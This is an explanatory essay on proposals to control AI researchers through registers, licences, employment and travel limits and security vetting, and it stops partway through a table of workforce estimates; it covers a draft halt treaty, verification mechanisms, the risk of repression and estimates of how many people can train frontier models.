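# Registries, licences and employment restrictions for AI researchers

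## Why some proposals control people as well as chips

Controls on AI researchers are legal measures aimed at the people who know how to build the most capable AI systems. A government might keep a list of these people, require them to hold licences, limit which employers they can join or where they can travel, or pay them to work on something else. China's travel controls of 2026 are a real example, but most such measures exist only in proposals to slow or halt AI development, alongside the better-known idea of controlling computer chips.

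These proposals concern frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Chips are much easier to find and count than skilled people are to follow, so anyone arguing for controls on people has to start with what controls on chips can and cannot limit.

### What goes into a frontier model

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts until the model does well at its task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the work in stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the model learns general patterns of language and knowledge. In post-training,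 they train it further on narrower sets of examples and reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct piece of mathematics.

AI progress depends on compute, algorithms and data. Compute is computing power, which researchers measure in arithmetic operations. Algorithms are the methods, from the design of the model to the procedure that adjusts its weights. Data is the material the model learns from. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute behind the largest models has risen about fivefold a year and the size of training datasets about 2.5-fold, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year.

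Compute is the expensive part. The same report puts the computing cost of one frontier training run at roughly $500 million. Anthropic, a leading developer, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, which researches AI trends.

Compute is also the input that governments can most easily see. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Algorithms are harder to locate, and can leave a company in a published paper, a copied file or somebody's memory. So can training know-how, which is the knowledge a team needs to train a frontier model successfully. Part of this is tacit knowledge, which people gain by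 practice and pass on in person, and which documents do not fully convey.

### Why a limit on chips weakens over time

Suppose governments agree to cap the compute used to train any one model. The cap prevents a given capability only as long as that capability requires more compute than the cap allows.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how fast the requirement falls. They analysed about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 for which they had scores on standard tests of predicting text. They started from a known formula for a model's prediction error, L:

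L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, E is the error that remains however large the model grows, and the other letters are constants. A training run takes roughly 6 × N × D of compute. The researchers then gave N and D more weight each year, so that a later model counted as bigger than an earlier one of the same size, and fitted the rate of growth to the data. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, which most writers round to three.

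If the number of chips needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, a model that at first needs 27,000 chips running for three months will need 9,000 after one year, 3,000 after two and 1,000 after three. Inspectors who at first had to watch only sites with tens of thousands of chips would then have to watch every site with a thousand or more. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider what happens if this trend continues until ordinary home computers become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

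The threefold figure is very uncertain. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates only about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, gives a best guess of tenfold a year when post-training and better data are included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He also accepts that one of his earlier estimates may have been up to nine times too fast. The table applies three of these rates to the same 27,000 chips.

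| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 16,900 chips | 10,500 chips | 6,600 chips |
| 3-fold | 9,000 chips | 3,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
| 10-fold | 2,700 chips | 270 chips | 27 chips |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher figure, finding that the computing later developers needed to match earlier models fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where Barnett and Scher also work and whose researchers wrote the draft treaty, so a good deal of the case for restricting research comes from a single institute that wants a halt. Still, the limit weakens at every rate in the table. A government could probably keep up with a 1.6-fold rate by lowering the threshold now and then, but at tenfold the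 limit is close to useless within three years.

A steady average also hides sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the 2017 model design that most leading systems still use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. In the worked example, a jump of that size would reduce the requirement from 27,000 chips to 3,750 with little or no warning. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were a later jump. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an August 2025 finding that they were as large an improvement as the transformer on some tests.

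DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, is the usual example of methods making up for hardware. Its developers reported that the full training took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on better chips and performed about as well or worse, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers. The American ban on advanced chips hurt DeepSeek, and its chief executive called it the company's real problem, but the company still got near the frontier.

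Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) present serious evidence on the other side in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern model, undid its improvements and measured how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested gave a gain of less than tenfold in total, whereas the trend of Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain for the whole period. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to two changes that help more in larger training runs: the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about eightfold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one.

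If this pattern holds at full scale, a group confined to a small cluster gains much less from new algorithms than the threefold figure suggests, and a limit on chips by itself slows algorithmic progress. That is a large assumption because, as Epoch AI notes, the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations and the conclusions extrapolate five orders of magnitude further, to 10^23.

### How little hardware the research has needed

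Whether a limit on chips also limits research depends on how much hardware researchers use to find new methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he read the original paper, added up the operations in its experiments where the paper gave enough detail, and estimated the capacity of the hardware used.

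About half of the innovations would have been possible on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip. A limit on total operations, set at the amount used to train the 2019 model GPT-2, would also have allowed about half. The transformer came out of experiments on a single machine with eight older chips, which by Barnett's figures had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. A quarter of the innovations required almost no computation because they were faster ways of getting a mathematically identical result, though some of these needed many chips for a short test.

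Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, at the price Scher and colleagues give. That is more hardware than a hobbyist owns, but a university department or small firm could easily afford it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) calls a cluster of this size "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find every one in the world.

The study's gaps could bias its result in either direction. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later, larger tests that show whether an idea still works at scale. Industry researchers report that many ideas that succeed in small trials fail in larger ones. Barnett's sample also excludes the closed laboratories and all post-training work. But researchers under a strict limit would use less compute where they could, so his count may overstate how much a limit would have blocked. The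 hardware behind a typical innovation has also roughly doubled each year. On that trend, the median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028, which inspectors would have a better chance of finding.

The evidence suggests that people can find and first test many useful ideas on hardware that no inspector will notice, but that proving them at full scale takes a cluster that inspectors might well notice. A limit on chips would therefore slow this research without stopping it. Barnett concludes that such limits probably need legal restrictions alongside them, and he adds in his 2026 paper that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research. Restrictions on research have to apply to people, and few people have the skills to advance the frontier.

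Human researchers may not remain the right people to watch. AI systems already do part of the research at the leading companies, and Scher expects them to do a substantial share, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Software is far easier to copy than a trained researcher's skills, and a list of names would not show where it is running. Barnett accepts that restrictions on human researchers would then be far less effective. The case for controlling people is therefore strongest early, while progress still depends mainly on human researchers.

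### Five controls on people

Listing means keeping an official register of named people who know how to train AI systems, so that the authorities can follow their work or movements. A listed researcher might have to report a change of job or answer an inspector's questions once a year, but being listed does not by itself forbid them from doing anything.

Licensing makes certain AI work illegal without a personal licence, much as surgery is illegal without a medical licence. The state can attach conditions to the licence and revoke it if the holder breaks them.

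Employment limits govern whom a researcher may work for. Some come from contracts. A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for a time after leaving, and garden leave is a notice period in which the employer keeps paying a departing employee who may not work for anyone. A statute can also forbid work for particular foreign employers.

Some travel limits only require a person to ask permission before a trip. The strictest is an exit ban, a government order that forbids a person to leave the country.

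Paid alternatives are salaries or grants for other work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. Their draft would put many AI researchers out of a job, making them obvious recruits for a secret project.

Most of the other controls need some kind of register, because border officers cannot stop a researcher whose name they do not have, and an agency cannot offer a salary to people it has not identified. Contract terms are the exception, since an employer knows its own staff.

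In AI policy, "register" and "licence" can also refer to schemes that cover models or companies rather than people. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national database of frontier models, to which developers would report each model's size, training compute, data and general design before release. It expressly leaves out licensing. Other proposals would have governments license companies to develop AI. Either scheme can give a government a good deal of information about a firm and its products, but neither covers engineers who resign and take their know-how with them.

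### Two motives

Governments can want such controls for two reasons. One is to prevent dangerous AI development anywhere, which is the aim of the draft treaty. The other is to keep a national lead by stopping know-how from reaching rival countries while work at home continues at full speed. Limits on chips also fall short for this second purpose. Barnett judged that American export controls on AI hardware were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states already had enough chips for the research. China's travel controls appear to be mainly for keeping a national lead, though a government can have both motives.

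The motives lead to different rules for the same person. A researcher might move from a laboratory in Beijing to one in San Francisco. If China and the United States have both joined an agreement to halt frontier development, the move matters little, as long as the American authorities know about it and the new job is permitted work. If each country is trying to stay ahead of the other, China would want to prevent such moves and the United States would want more of them. Paid alternatives also differ. Under a halt, the money draws people out of frontier research altogether, whereas a government protecting its lead would pay them to continue that research at home.

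The difference is greatest over who may read the register. Under a halt, each side needs proof that the other has no secret project, so inspectors from the rival state must be able to check the names and interview the people listed. A government guarding its lead has good reason to keep those inspectors from seeing the register, because it lists the people its rivals would most like to hire.

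## What has been proposed for tracking AI researchers

People who draft AI treaties have worked out how to track researchers in much less detail than how to track chips. The fullest attempt is a November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would halt work towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, and a technical body beneath it would settle definitions and coordinate inspections. Article VIII covers the research that would have to stop, and Article IX covers how countries would check that it had stopped.

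The draft is an illustration, and no government has adopted it. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, states that its authors are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law.

### What researchers could no longer do

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research: better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored data centres or getting around the compute limits, better ways to manufacture AI chips, and better chip designs. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

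The technical body's Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes. Controlled research could continue, but the government of the country concerned would have to monitor it and open it to the division for review. Banned research would have to stop. Scher and colleagues leave it to the division to assign the four kinds of research to these classes, and the division could move the boundary as the field changes.

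Party states would also have to avoid assisting banned research. The draft counts funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, supplying controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration as assistance. The list is long because a project can span several countries. For example, a company in one country might hire an engineer in a second who operates chips in a third. Scher and colleagues want each of the three governments to be responsible for its own part.

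These duties fall on governments, so a professor or publisher would have to obey them only after their own country passed a law. Teaching looks especially hard to legislate for. It is unclear whether the ban covers only new findings or also covers training methods that are already widely known, which matters greatly to a university computer science department.

An American law against publishing AI methods would also face a constitutional challenge. Scher and colleagues rely on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private person works it out independently. Nobody knows whether that rule is compatible with the First Amendment. The Supreme Court might have decided this after the government sued *The Progressive* in 1979 to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

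### How governments would watch them

Under Article IX, each party state would give a domestic agency three jobs. The agency would maintain relationships with researchers and organisations working close to restricted research, so that they knew what was restricted. It would penalise those who carried out restricted research. It would also run a secure channel for reporting restricted discoveries made by accident, and pass the reports to Research Controls.

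The penalties would have to be proportionate to the violation but heavy enough to deter. Scher and colleagues cite the fines and prison terms in the 1946 Act as a precedent. In a footnote, they suggest that countries might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

Because the United States and China would not trust each other's agencies, the draft adds international checks. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers. Research Controls could monitor the employment status of anyone who had worked on restricted topics or was now working near them. The two countries could place auditors inside high-risk organisations, including former AI research companies. Article IX introduces these checks with the words "could include", so they are options for the division to develop, and the article would not bind any country to a particular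 one.

Monitoring employment is the proposal closest to a register, because following job changes requires a list of names. Auditing has a precedent in nuclear power, where the American regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial plant. Auditing a software company would be harder, though, because a forbidden experiment can look much like a permitted one.

### One researcher under the draft

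Suppose an engineer called Anna Weber has spent four years improving pre-training methods at an AI company in San Francisco. When the agreement takes effect, Research Controls puts her work in the banned class. Her employer may keep selling access to its existing models but must close her project, and a new American statute makes it an offence for her to continue the work elsewhere.

The American agency then contacts her to explain the rules. Scher and colleagues do not say how the agency would find her. It would probably start with company records and the author lists of technical reports, and would miss people who appear in neither.

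Weber takes a job at a firm that builds AI to read medical scans, which the draft allows and encourages. Her move goes into whatever record the authorities keep of former frontier researchers, though it is unclear whether she, her old employer or her new one has to report it. American and Chinese officials may interview her while another American official watches for misconduct. If the firm's work is hard to tell apart from restricted research, auditors from both countries may also be stationed there.

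Two years later she finds a way to train the scan-reading model with half the compute, and realises it would work just as well on a general-purpose model. She reports it through the secure channel. If Research Controls classes the method as banned, the United States has to stop her from publishing it, teaching it or helping a friend abroad to use it. The division might also decide that her whole project is now too close to the frontier. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body could redraw the boundary the same day. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

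Neither article restricts Weber's travel or sets an end date for monitoring her employment. The agreement has no expiry date, and Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last decades, so she could be monitored until she retires.

### Scher's catalogue of checks

Scher's 2026 paper examines how to detect a breach. He considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with hidden data centres and excellent security. An established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, known to inspectors and generally law-abiding, might break the rules. Academics and small groups, some acting from conviction, might continue with few resources, and would probably make slow progress unless they found a new approach to AI.

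Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. About half act on people.

| Purpose | Number | Aimed at people | Aimed at code, models or chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowing, interviews, intelligence gathering, lie detection, sting operations | Searches of files and computers |
| Monitoring declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Auditors, monitoring software on work devices, signed statements, review of research plans and papers, secured workplaces | AI review of code, checks on chip design and manufacture, tests of finished models |
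| Checking the use of declared chips | 5 | None directly | Review of training code and data, limits on which models may run |
| Stopping the spread of dangerous AI and methods | 3 | None directly | Security for models, algorithms and data |

Within each group he ranks the mechanisms by informally weighing costs against benefits. Among the ways to find covert projects, whistleblowing comes first, and lie detection and sting operations come last. At declared organisations, AI review of code comes first, and secured workplaces, where researchers could not bring in personal devices, come last.

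Some intrusive measures still rank high. Software that records what researchers do on their work devices is third of twelve. Many employers already use such software, but having outside inspectors oversee it would be new. The catalogue also includes lie detection, although Scher acknowledges that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. He thinks even a weak signal could be a reason to investigate further. That standard is worrying because an unreliable test applied to thousands of honest researchers would cast suspicion on many of them.

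Several controls on people are also ready now. Interviews, traditional intelligence gathering and signed statements of compliance need no new technology, whereas Scher expects monitoring chip use to require much more research. A government that had to act quickly would therefore probably start with these controls.

### Registration by self-declaration

Scher writes that an agreement would probably require high-risk organisations and individuals to declare themselves to the inspectors and accept monitoring. This requirement is the closest thing to a register in the catalogue. By "high-risk" he means relatively likely to carry out restricted research that matters, either because their legitimate work resembles it or because they have the expertise and resources to do it.

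Self-declaration suits established companies and their staff, who have a lot to lose and whom inspectors could identify anyway. It would do little about a secret state project, whose members their government would protect, or about an academic who had already decided to break the law. A list could still help indirectly, because if inspectors found a skilled researcher who should have declared but had not, they would have a reason to ask questions without first proving that any forbidden research had taken place.

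Scher expects the law itself to deter much of the research, because most people and companies obey prohibitions, investors would withdraw, and the research would become stigmatized. He informally estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. The estimate is not based on data, and he calls it speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced.

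If he is right, and if progress slows in proportion to effort, the gain is large. In the earlier example, three years of threefold annual progress cut the number of chips a model needed from 27,000 to 1,000. With a tenth of the effort, the model would still need about 19,400 chips after three years. Ten years at that level of effort would produce about as much algorithmic progress as one ordinary year.

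That proportion is probably too favourable. Researchers often duplicate each other's work, so losing 90% of the effort may remove less than 90% of the ideas. The draft treaty cites a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development, and a remaining 1% that included many of them would be far more productive than its size suggests. A criminal law also does not deter a government that ordered the research. The threat of exposure and retaliation by other countries would have to deter secret state projects instead.

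Neither text works out the details of a register, such as the form, the test for who must fill it in, the deadline, who may read the answers and how a name would be removed. Scher deliberately leaves open which research an agreement would restrict, and without that nobody can say who is high-risk. Scher and colleagues describe the people to monitor only as those who have worked on restricted topics or now work near them.

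Proposals for model registries do not include a list of individual researchers. This is true even of a strict one published by the Carnegie Endowment (2023), which would make it illegal to use an unregistered large model.

### Security vetting at AI companies

Governments already examine named individuals in detail through security clearances. In the United States, interest in similar vetting at AI companies comes mainly from people who want to protect an American lead. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with clearances, expected an intelligence bill to increase counterintelligence work in AI labs and make personnel vetting more central.

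The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, takes partial steps in this direction. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies to secure the companies' technology, and lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the help agencies may offer. It also starts work on a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help with national security, which would need a list of names too, presumably of volunteers. Neither measure requires every frontier researcher to hold a clearance.

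A week later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could have access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended the models worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff's access to them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Officials had earlier floated a general bar on foreign employees' access to frontier models, according to press reports cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, but industry opposition had kept it out of an executive order.

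*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that, instead of barring foreign staff, companies vet them according to what they can access. Most would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. Those who test unreleased models for dangerous weapons or hacking capabilities would also be asked about their travel, business ties and continuing contacts in certain countries. The few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would undergo vetting close to that for a government clearance, with a detailed questionnaire, an assessment of foreign influence and financial weakness, and continuous checks afterwards.

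This is much closer to a working system than Article IX, because it vets people according to their access. A company knows who can open the file that holds the weights, and nobody has to judge how near a person's skills are to the frontier. But relying on access also limits its use in a halt, because an engineer who resigns loses access and no longer has to be vetted, but still has the know-how.

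The case against excluding foreigners altogether is strong. As of July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and China recruits from the same group. Harsh restrictions could drive these researchers to a rival country, and they would take with them the knowledge the restrictions were meant to protect.

Even graduated vetting is difficult in California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters. An employer there who commissions certain background reports must tell the employee, obtain written permission and offer a copy, but counterintelligence specialists do not want to hand over such material. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and give the company only a recommendation. That would solve the employer's problem, but it could leave a researcher who lost access with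 no way to see or contest the evidence.

Slow clearance is another obstacle. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), existing hiring and clearance procedures are too slow to bring outside AI experts into government during a national security crisis. A halt that required clearing thousands of people at short notice would face the same problem on a larger scale.

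### The danger of repression

A government that knows where every leading AI researcher works, and has notes of what they said in interviews, could use that information to keep a critic out of a job or stop a scientist from emigrating. It could also declare an inconvenient line of research too close to the boundary. Scher warns that, without adequate safeguards, governments could use the mechanisms in his catalogue for political repression and to suppress legitimate research.

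Published opposition specifically to tracking researchers is hard to find, and critics have concentrated on hardware controls. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025) criticises an earlier paper by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis as an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap", but it objects mostly to chip tracking, built-in kill switches and centralised data centres. Its general complaint, that such measures may do more harm than the danger they are meant to prevent, applies at least as well to registries of researchers.

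Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the tracking of researchers, but they consider the present course more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. A halt, they argue, would leave time to build institutions that could prevent this. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They think multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency could reduce the remaining risk.

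The comparison will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without an agreement. Even they could want a halt and still reject a register of individuals, because the comparison is between the whole agreement and no agreement. To defend the register, Scher and colleagues would have to show that whistleblowers, chip monitoring and automated checks on companies are not enough without it. There is some reason to doubt this, because Scher ranks whistleblowing first for finding covert projects and considers it minimally invasive.

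The existing powers they cite are all American, and people in the United States can challenge such powers in court, as *The Progressive* did. Researchers in China would have far less protection under the same articles. The draft's safeguard against misconduct in an interview is an observer from the researcher's own country, who would offer little protection to a researcher threatened by their own government.

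The rules on information make this worse. Article IX calls for as much confidentiality as possible, but Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, including any registers, unfiltered to the United States and China. A Chinese scientist who spoke frankly to an American interviewer would have to assume that Beijing could read the notes. The draft protects whistleblowers' identities, but it does not explain how the body can keep them secret if it must withhold nothing.

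Multilateral control would help somewhat, because neither the United States nor China could keep a wider definition of restricted research in force for more than thirty days without the other's consent. But this limit applies only to the treaty's definition, and Articles VIII and IX do not prevent a government from passing a broader law at home. Researchers may ask Research Controls to clarify or move the boundary, but only states can bring a complaint under the dispute procedure. Article IX gives a monitored person no right to know about the monitoring or to appeal it.

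When they announced the draft, Scher and colleagues promised a later post on the threat of authoritarianism. Since then, the blog of their team, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, has listed posts on compute thresholds, covert projects and countries outside the agreement, but none on authoritarianism through 9 September 2026. Some of the missing protections would be easy to draft: notice to the person listed, an appeal to a court, an expiry date for each entry, and a ban on using the register for anything else. These would work best in countries whose courts can already overrule the government, but researchers are most at risk in countries without such courts.

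## How many people can train a frontier model

Estimates of how many people can train a frontier model range from fewer than 150 to tens of millions. They differ mainly because they count different groups, from people who could run a whole project to anyone who has taken an online course. The number matters for a register because Scher and colleagues defend tracking partly by arguing that top researchers are few enough for governments to follow a large share of them. If inspectors interviewed everyone on the register once a year, they would need to do about 20 interviews every working day for 5,000 people, or about 4,000 a day for a million.

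### People who could lead a training run

The draft treaty's smallest figure comes from David Luan, who was running Amazon's artificial general intelligence lab when the journalist Alex Heath interviewed him in August 2025 for *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, an episode of the podcast *Decoder*. Heath asked how many people could plan and carry out the whole training of a frontier model. Luan said it depended on how strict one wanted to be, and that he would trust "probably sub-150" people with a huge computing budget. He said about 500 more would be extremely valuable on a project that already had enough of those 150, and agreed that the total was probably below 1,000.

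Luan is well placed to judge, because he led research and engineering at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, when it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and then led Google's work on large language models. But he was giving an opinion in conversation, and he named nobody and described no method. His test is also whether he would trust someone, which depends heavily on what they have already done. Few organisations have paid for a frontier training run, so few people have had the chance to earn that trust, and some who haven't had the chance might do the job well. He probably also knows the American labs best. In the same interview he says DeepSeek surprised the world by moving straight to reasoning models, which suggests that well-informed people can overlook a capable team.

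Luan also explains why the group at the top may stay small. The makers of a word processor can assign the save function to one engineer and cloud storage to another, and the two hardly need to talk. A frontier project has only one product, the finished set of weights. A decision in pre-training affects the later fine-tuning, the reinforcement learning (training by reward) and the speed at which the model runs, often in ways nobody predicted. Adding people therefore causes problems sooner than in ordinary software, and Luan would rather have ten of the best engineers than 100 middling ones. GeekWire describes his own lab as a small, focused research group.

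Other insiders have given similar figures. In Brookings' *Researchers United*, a venture capitalist recalls an accomplished AI technologist saying that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Eight sources gave Reuters figures for the elite group ranging from a few dozen to around a thousand, in a report that Gulf Times reprinted as *OpenAI, Google, xAI vie for superstar AI talent*. *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* (Mealha, 2026) puts the number of people able to build frontier systems at scale at perhaps a few hundred. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of these figures comes with a count and people in a small industry hear each other's guesses.

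Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks the pool is far larger. He said the industry could probably find many thousands of capable people, and that tens or hundreds of thousands probably exist (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). He was talking about people able to discover the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence, including people no lab has yet hired. In his view, some companies had simply decided to chase "a few shiny names".

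Both executives had something to gain from their answers. Altman said Meta had been offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, so he had an interest in suggesting that stars were replaceable. Luan, whom Amazon had hired along with most of his start-up's technical team, defended the high price of experienced researchers as rational.

The two views are compatible, because Luan was counting people ready to lead a project now, while Altman was counting people who could do the work if given the chance. Luan himself says that some of the best researchers entered the field only three or four years earlier. He thinks newcomers from physics or quantitative finance become useful very quickly, as long as they work with "a couple of folks" who have learned from earlier training runs.

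Watching 150 people would cost little, but a register of them would have to be almost complete if a project needs only a couple of them to guide a team of bright newcomers. A register that included 95% of the 150 would still miss seven or eight people, and a government with enough chips could build a secret project around them.

### Counting names in technical reports

To measure a larger group, Scher and colleagues count the people credited with working on new models. Many developers list these people in a technical report or announcement published with the model. The counts in the draft's notes come from one such list for each of six companies.

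| Company | Model | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 | 1,135 |
| Meta | Llama 3 | 559 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 470 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 199 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | 177 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | 168 |
| Total | | 2,708 |

Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough detail to count their skilled staff, and other companies may also have skilled teams. Scher and colleagues therefore raise the total to "on the order of 5,000". They do not show how they estimated the number of people added for these companies, which is nearly half of the total.

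The number of names counted depends on how generously each company gives credit. Google supplies 1,135 of the names, or 42%. In its next major report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google thanks more than 3,000 people, including operations staff, which is more than all six lists combined. The Gemini workforce may well have grown, but some of the increase probably comes from crediting a wider range of contributors. Replacing 1,135 with 3,000 raises the total to about 4,570. Scaling that up by the same proportion as before for the missing companies gives about 8,400, which is over 3,000 more than the original estimate.

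Two reports on A.X, a South Korean family of models, have short contributor lists that sort people into groups. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) names 25 core contributors and 35 other contributors. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), published seven months later, names 43 people by role: 18 in model engineering, 20 in data engineering, two in computing infrastructure, and three in business and compliance.

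Those three business and compliance staff also appear in the earlier report, but only as "contributors", so anyone counting names in January would have taken them for engineers. They make up only 7% of the later list, and removing such staff would not change the total much. Google's operations staff could be a larger share, but Google does not say how many there are.

The two A.X reports also show that adding up the credits in every report a company issues counts some people twice. The reports contain 103 credits, but 35 names appear in both, leaving 68 different people, so the sum is too high by about half. Scher and colleagues avoid most of this error by using one list per company. They may still count a researcher twice if that person moved between companies, such as from Google to OpenAI, between the two reports. Such moves are common enough to matter. Cheon and colleagues mark ten of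 their 60 contributors as having changed affiliation since doing the work.

Newer lists from the leading labs would improve the count. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a survey of 85 DeepSeek developers and researchers, all of whom used the model for programming in their daily work. DeepSeek therefore has at least 85 technical staff and probably many more, since it credited 199 people on an earlier model. The survey does not show whether the team has grown.

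### Leading and contributing

A list of 3,000 names does not show who made the decisions. Luan told Heath that a young researcher who joins an organisation of that size has little chance of trying out an idea, because so many senior people are ahead of them. Many people credited on a frontier model may therefore know one part of the process very well but little about how the parts fit together.

Cheon and colleagues list core contributors separately, and these make up 42% of the names. Applying that share to 5,000 people would give an unreliable estimate of about 2,100, because the company decided who counted as core and a small team probably has a larger share of core contributors than Google does. Luan's 650 leaders and valuable contributors would be about 13% of the 5,000.

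DeepSeek's experience suggests that counting only the people who invent new training methods would leave out important people. For the post-training of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company used standard methods and put nearly all its effort into the tasks and simulated workplaces in which the model practised. It credits these with essentially all of the improvement. The know-how of the engineers who built them would be very valuable to a rival project. At the A.X project, data engineers slightly outnumbered model engineers.

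The same work shows why today's lists may overstate how many people a future project needs. Making good training tasks used to take a lot of manual effort. DeepSeek now has AI agents set up many of the programming tasks, attempt them, inspect the results and fix the faults. A secret project with such agents could perhaps do without some of the people a 2024 report would have credited.

### Conferences, chip companies and basic skills

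The numbers rise quickly outside the leading labs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 70,000 attendees at top AI conferences. This includes students, recruiters and specialists in subjects far from frontier training, and may count people who attend several conferences more than once, depending on how the estimate was made. It also misses engineers who work on frontier models but don't attend. Attendance is a reasonable measure of the research community from which a lab might recruit, but a poor one of how many people can train a frontier model today.

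Scher and colleagues estimate the hardware workforce at 896,000 by adding up the employees of ten companies, including the chip manufacturers TSMC and Intel, the chip designer Nvidia, and ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. More than half of these people work for Samsung or Huawei, which also make phones and many other products. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the core technical staff are probably a small part of the total, and that the crucial researchers may number only a few thousand. The total mostly shows that a register of whole companies would be far too broad. They suggest that monitoring chip manufacturers would be cheaper than monitoring individuals, because small groups would struggle to build their own factories.

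One estimate puts the number of people with basic AI skills between several million and tens of millions. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, had 8 million users in April 2025, and about 4.8 million people had taken a popular online course in machine learning. There are also an estimated 47 million professional software developers worldwide. These groups overlap a great deal, and none of the figures measures ability. Somebody who once downloaded a model counts as a Hugging Face user, and most professional programmers have never trained a language model.

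The draft's estimate of the relevant population was 5,000. In 2026 Scher described it as plausibly thousands or tens of thousands, with tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. He based this on the draft's figures, not a new count. The difference still matters for a register, because listing 30,000 people would require six times as many interviews as listing 5,000.

Analysts met the same problem before frontier models became big business. Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold (2019), in *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce*, compared three estimates of the world's AI workforce:

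| Estimate by | People | Who seems to count |
|---|---|---|
| Element AI, a Canadian AI company | 22,000 | People with doctorates who could work on AI research |
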